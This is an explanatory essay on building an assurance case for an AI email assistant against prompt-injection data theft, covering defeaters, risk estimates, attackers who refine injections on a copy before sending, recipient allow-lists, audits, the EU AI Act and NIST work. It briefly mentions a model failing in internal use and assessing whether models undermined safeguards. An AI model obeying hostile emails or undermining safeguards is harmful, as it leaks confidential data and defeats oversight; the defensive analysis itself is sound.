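In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training, and not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

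An email assistant is a much smaller subject than the training of a frontier model, but an attacker who learns how a company tested its assistant can look for whatever the tests left out. Most aircraft parts don't have this problem, since a pump, for example, doesn't fail more often because somebody has read its test report.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, or a step in the argument for it, might be false. Some defeaters contradict the claim directly, as when a confidential file turns up at a competitor. Others undermine the evidence, such as a discovery that the testers used an old version. Still others show that sound evidence doesn't support the claim, for instance because the testers were much less skilled than the likely attackers.

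The writer of a case can answer a defeater with more evidence, weaken the claim until the defeater no longer applies, or list the defeater as an open problem. In eliminative argumentation, a method that John Goodenough and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, confidence in a claim grows as people find defeaters and eliminate them. This works only if they look hard for defeaters, since eliminating every one on a short list does nothing about those nobody thought of.

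### The case for the assistant

Suppose a company wants an assistant that reads its mail and files and can send messages to anyone. A person reviews some messages before they go out. The company adopts this top claim:

> Hostile messages will cause version 4.2, with its current tools and permissions, to send confidential data to outsiders less than once a year on average. Attackers can email the company but have no access to its accounts.

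The claim depends on six smaller ones.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. At most 1 in 10,000 outside messages is hostile | Security staff read a random sample | A good attack looks like ordinary business, so the readers miss it |
| 2. At most 2% of hostile messages make the assistant try to send confidential data out | Outside testers attack a copy of the real system | Real attackers are better than the testers |
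| 3. Reviewers stop at least half of those attempts | Planted requests over several weeks | A message that fools the model may also fool the reviewer |
| 4. Data can leave only through messages that reviewers can stop | A program tries every other route | An update adds a route, such as link previews |
| 5. The system in use is the one that was tested | Records of the model version and settings | The supplier changes the model without changing its name |
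| 6. The company would notice a theft | Staff compare the assistant's log with the mail server's | The theft looks like a routine reply |

The five questions from the first section apply to every entry in the middle column. For sub-claim 2, a seller might offer the model's answers to questions such as "Would you forward a confidential file if an email told you to?" These answers are poor evidence, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) explain in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, because the question states the relevant facts in a few lines and offers a choice between simple answers. A working agent has to find those facts among many emails, files and chats, and then act through tools. They concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the link between answers and actions is an open empirical question. Until somebody establishes that link, the seller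 needs to test the agent itself.

A test of the agent can still be too short. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access. The company concluded that tests are most useful when their tasks resemble real ones in kind and length. If the assistant works through a whole morning's mail in one session, a test in which it reads only one message doesn't fully support sub-claim 2.

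Sub-claim 5 is particularly hard for outsiders to check. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, writes that even when the inspector's tools are open source, no outsider can confirm that the inspected system is the one in use. With operating systems, she notes, others can check what they are running against a published fingerprint for each component. A company that rents its model may have to rely on a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of every change.

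Following a message through the system helps to find missing sub-claims. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places checks at the points where an agent takes in information, plans, acts and reviews its results, and adds logging throughout. The agents it surveys also have a learning stage, in which they update their memory. The table above has no sub-claim about memory, but the case needs one if the assistant can save notes for later sessions, because a single hostile message could then influence the assistant for months.

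### Estimating the number of thefts

The first three sub-claims supply the numbers for an estimate. The company receives 50,000 outside messages a month. If 1 in 10,000 is hostile, that makes 5 a month, or 60 a year. If 2% of those succeed, the company should expect

60 × 0.02 = 1.2 thefts a year.

If review stops half of them, the expected number is 0.6.

If thefts occur independently and at a steady rate, an expected 0.6 thefts a year means the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45%. Without review, the chance is about 70%. A company that could not survive one theft should write its top claim about this probability rather than the expected number of thefts.

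All the numbers are invented, so how the result changes with them matters more than the result itself. The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their starting values.

| Input | Starting value | Better case | Worse case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside messages a month | 50,000 | 10,000: 0.12 thefts a year | 200,000: 2.4 |
| Share that are hostile | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000: 0.06 | 1 in 1,000: 6 |
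| Hostile messages that succeed | 2% | 0.2%: 0.06 | 20%: 6 |
| Successes that review stops | 50% | 90%: 0.12 | 13.6%: 1.04 |

The 13.6% is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. If reviewers did no better, the company would slightly exceed its limit of one theft a year.

The company can count its messages exactly, but it will struggle to measure what share of them are hostile. By the rule of three, staff would have to read about 30,000 random messages and find none hostile to show that the share is below 1 in 10,000. That would take 250 hours at two messages a minute, and staff may not recognise a well-disguised attack.

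The share of hostile email also changes. SC Media cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious prompt injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025. If hostile email grew that fast, it would triple in a year, and so would the estimate. Attacks on web pages may not be a good guide to email, but the company has no better reason to assume the share will stay constant.

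Even the inputs the company can test are uncertain. Suppose the 2% comes from 10 successes in 500 independent attacks. The true rate could then reasonably be from about 1% to 3.6%, so the estimate with review would range from 0.3 to 1.1 thefts a year. If the 50% comes from reviewers catching 15 of 30 planted requests, the true share could be as low as 31%. If both inputs are as unfavorable as these ranges allow, the company should expect about 1.5 thefts a year. The evidence is therefore compatible with the top claim but doesn't establish it.

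The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes early efforts by developers and outside researchers to turn tests of safeguards into estimates of the remaining risk. These estimates account for how well the safeguards work together. The email estimate needs to do the same, because multiplying by one half assumes that reviewers catch half of the attacks that have *already* fooled the model. If the safeguards tend to fail on the same attacks, as in EchoLeak, reviewers could catch far fewer.

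### An attacker who can retry

The estimate assumes that each hostile message comes from a different attacker who tries only once. But a targeted attacker can send 50 different messages. If each independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If review stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the chance is still about 40%. These figures are rough because repeated attempts are not independent, as the results in system cards showed.

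Practice breaks the estimate more thoroughly. Suppose an attacker buys the same assistant, works on a message until it succeeds 80% of the time, and then sends it to the company once. The estimate counts this as one more hostile message and adds

1 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 expected thefts.

The correct addition is 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is 40 times as much. One such attacker a year would bring the total to about 1.0, and two would bring it to 1.4. The company would hardly see a difference in its records, because the hostile share would still be about 1 in 10,000.

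This is a defeater for the step from the sub-claims to the top claim, because sub-claim 2 could be true of the hostile mail in the test while the top claim is false. The company could narrow the top claim to attackers who don't practise, but those who do are probably the ones it fears most. It could instead add a claim about how often a skilled attacker with a stated budget succeeds, and support it with an adaptive red-team test. It would then have to estimate how many such attackers it will face in a year, which is at least as hard as estimating the hostile share.

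### Limiting the assistant to approved recipients

A change to the system can make both of these estimates unnecessary. For example, the harness could refuse to send a message unless every recipient is on a list that the assistant cannot change. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the argument would then rest on outside controls instead of the model's good behaviour.

| Evidence | Before the limit | After the limit |
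|---|---|---|
| Share of messages that are hostile | Needed | Not needed |
| Attack success rate | Needed | Not needed |
| Reviewers' detection rate | Needed | Needed only for exceptions |
| Test of other ways for data to leave | Needed | Needed |
| Record of the version and settings in use | Needed | Needed |
| Test of the log | Needed | Needed |
| Proof that the harness refuses all other recipients | Not needed | Needed |
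| Check of the addresses on the list | Not needed | Needed |

The company can test the refusal as it would any limit enforced outside the model, by putting a program in the model's place. The program should try every field and feature that accepts an address, including blind copies, calendar invitations and shared files.

Checking the list takes more judgement. The new claim is that everyone who receives mail through an approved address is allowed to see anything the assistant can read. Mailing lists and forwarding mailboxes can make this false. So can a supplier's address, unless that supplier is entitled to see every other supplier's prices. A criminal may also take over an approved partner's mailbox, and the harness could not detect this.

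If the company needs to write to suppliers who may not see everything, it can either use labels that control which data may go to which recipient, as FIDES does, or keep the old estimate for the remaining risk. If 1 in 20 hostile messages is meant to get data sent to somebody on the list, that leaves three a year. If 2% of those succeed and there is no review, the company should expect 0.06 thefts a year. With this second option, it still needs the first two rows of the table for those messages.

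Suppose instead that everyone on the list may see everything, and that the buyer is 95% sure that this is true and that the harness enforces the list. As a pessimistic assumption, take it that the old rate of 1.2 thefts a year returns if the buyer is wrong. The expected number is

0.05 × 1.2 = 0.06 thefts a year,

a tenth of the earlier estimate with review. The attacker with 50 messages also loses most of the advantage of persistence. If the limit holds, none of the 50 can deliver data to a stranger by email, so the chance of success is at most 5% instead of 64%. This assumes that the buyer's 95% also covers the other ways out.

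The drawback of the limit is that the assistant can no longer answer a new customer by itself. If a person can approve exceptions, the reviewers' detection rate matters again for those messages. The case still covers only theft, so a company worried about forged messages needs a separate claim, with the attack success rate as part of the evidence.

### What certificates add

Sellers often answer security questions with a certificate, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certified company has shown an auditor that it assigns responsibility for AI, assesses AI's risks and impacts, and keeps improving how it handles them. The standard doesn't set a maximum attack success rate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses ISO 42001 appropriately, as one of the standards that inform its approach to risk.

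In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a company's security controls and, if the company chooses, its controls for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. Typical controls include removing former employees' access and approving software changes.

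Neither document measures whether a hostile email can redirect the assistant. A vendor with excellent access controls can sell an assistant against which 2% of attacks succeed, or 40%, so the certificate has an evidential weight close to 1 for sub-claim 2. It can still support other parts of the case. If the approved list is one of the controls in a Type 2 report, the report is good evidence that somebody reviews changes to the list. It can also support the claim that the vendor records each new version. The buyer should check the scope statement first, because the assistant may be newer than the audit or outside its scope.

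### Article 15 and NIST's standards work

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. They must resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must address poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. Hostile emails are plausibly inputs designed to make the model err, though the article doesn't mention prompt injection by name.

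No set figure defines "appropriate", so a provider has to argue for the level it chose, and an assurance case is a natural way to do so. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested. A buyer of a high-risk system can ask for those figures and then for the tests behind them. These duties start on the same dates as those in Article 14 and, like them, probably don't apply to an assistant for ordinary office mail.

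The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* in February 2026 to promote industry-led standards for secure agents. The law firm Pillsbury lists testing, evaluation and assurance among the initiative's subjects, and expects that the work could influence purchasing requirements. The NIST centre in charge, formerly CAISI, is now called CAISSI. It was renamed after an executive order that has federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

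NIST's ten design principles for agent identity, published in October, are the most useful of its recent documents for this case. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and only minimal, temporary, revocable access. Its permissions should stay separate from its decisions about what to try, and its actions should go into a record it can't alter. NIST writes that "guardrails alone are insufficient", and the approved list follows the same reasoning. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle, and a practical guide is still to come.

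Another October document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) from NIST, NSA and CISA, is less relevant than it sounds. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that breaks its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed, because an adversary directed them. The theft in the top claim would therefore not be a control incident, so a seller could truthfully report no control incidents even if hostile emails had stolen data.

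NIST is also revising its terminology for attacks. The November draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge, which could help a company write a precise threat model. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and was open for comment until 18 December.

### The Nimrod criticism

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the case had missed the danger and that careful work on it could have prevented the accident. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to document that assumption.

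The criticism applies to any assurance case whose writers would have reached the same conclusion about an unsafe system. Such a case is equally likely to be written whether its claim is true or false, so its evidential weight is 1. The email estimate would be easy to abuse in this way. A manager who needs the result to stay below one theft a year can assume that 1 in 20,000 messages is hostile instead of 1 in 10,000, and nobody could prove the assumption wrong.

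To fix this, the company should make it possible for the case to fail. Before testing, it should write down which results would make it reject the top claim. Someone who doesn't benefit from the launch should choose the uncertain inputs and look for defeaters, and any unresolved defeaters should stay in the document. The first version of the case above fails. Given the uncertainty in the tests, there could be 1.5 thefts a year, and a couple of practised attackers could push even the central estimate over the limit. On this evidence, the company should not let the assistant choose recipients without restriction.

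Haddon-Cave recommended calling the documents "risk cases" and making them short and easy to understand. OpenAI's guidelines include written dissents, "pre-mortems" (in which people imagine that a project has failed and ask why) and approval by senior leaders, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He doubts that completing every item on such a list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. For the email assistant, a company could likewise complete a red-team test, a log test and a training course for reviewers without anyone asking whether together they support the top claim.

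Outside assessors help most when they have a definite claim to test. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to undermine its safeguards during internal use. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. He welcomes the arrangement but argues it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

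None of this guarantees that people will look hard enough. Several organisations worked on the Nimrod's safety case, and they all assumed the aircraft was safe. A company that has used its assistant for two years without a known theft will be tempted to assume the assistant is safe too.

### When to reopen the case

An assurance case applies to one system in one setting, so it should list the changes that will prompt the company to review it.

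| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Attack success rate, if the case still relies on it, and whether the agent handles exceptions as before |
| New tool | Every way for data to leave, including combinations with existing tools |
| New data source | Who may see the new data, and whether strangers can write to it |
| Memory between sessions | How long one hostile message can affect the assistant |
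| New address on the approved list | Who receives mail sent there, and what they may see |
| New kind of attack made public | Any test result that came from older attacks |

With the recipient limit in place, some of these changes require less new evidence. A new model no longer requires a new attack success rate for the theft claim, because the harness blocks the same addresses whichever model is running. But connecting the payroll system could make the claim false even if nobody changes the model or the list, because people on the list may not be allowed to see salaries.

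Near misses should also reopen the case. In the version without the limit, the company expected reviewers to stop 0.6 attempted thefts a year, or 0.05 a month. If attempts are independent, the chance of reviewers stopping two in one month would be only about 0.1%, so two in a month would be strong evidence that one of the inputs is wrong, even if no data got out. After OpenAI paused its long-running model, it built new tests from the failures it had seen, added monitoring and restored only limited access. The company could likewise add each near miss to its tests before turning the assistant back on.

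Some changes go unnoticed, so the case also needs an expiry date. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that OpenAI has committed, under EU rules, to reconsider the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration raises the risk. The email assistant's approved list probably needs checking more often, because it takes an employee less than a minute to set a mailbox to forward outside the company.
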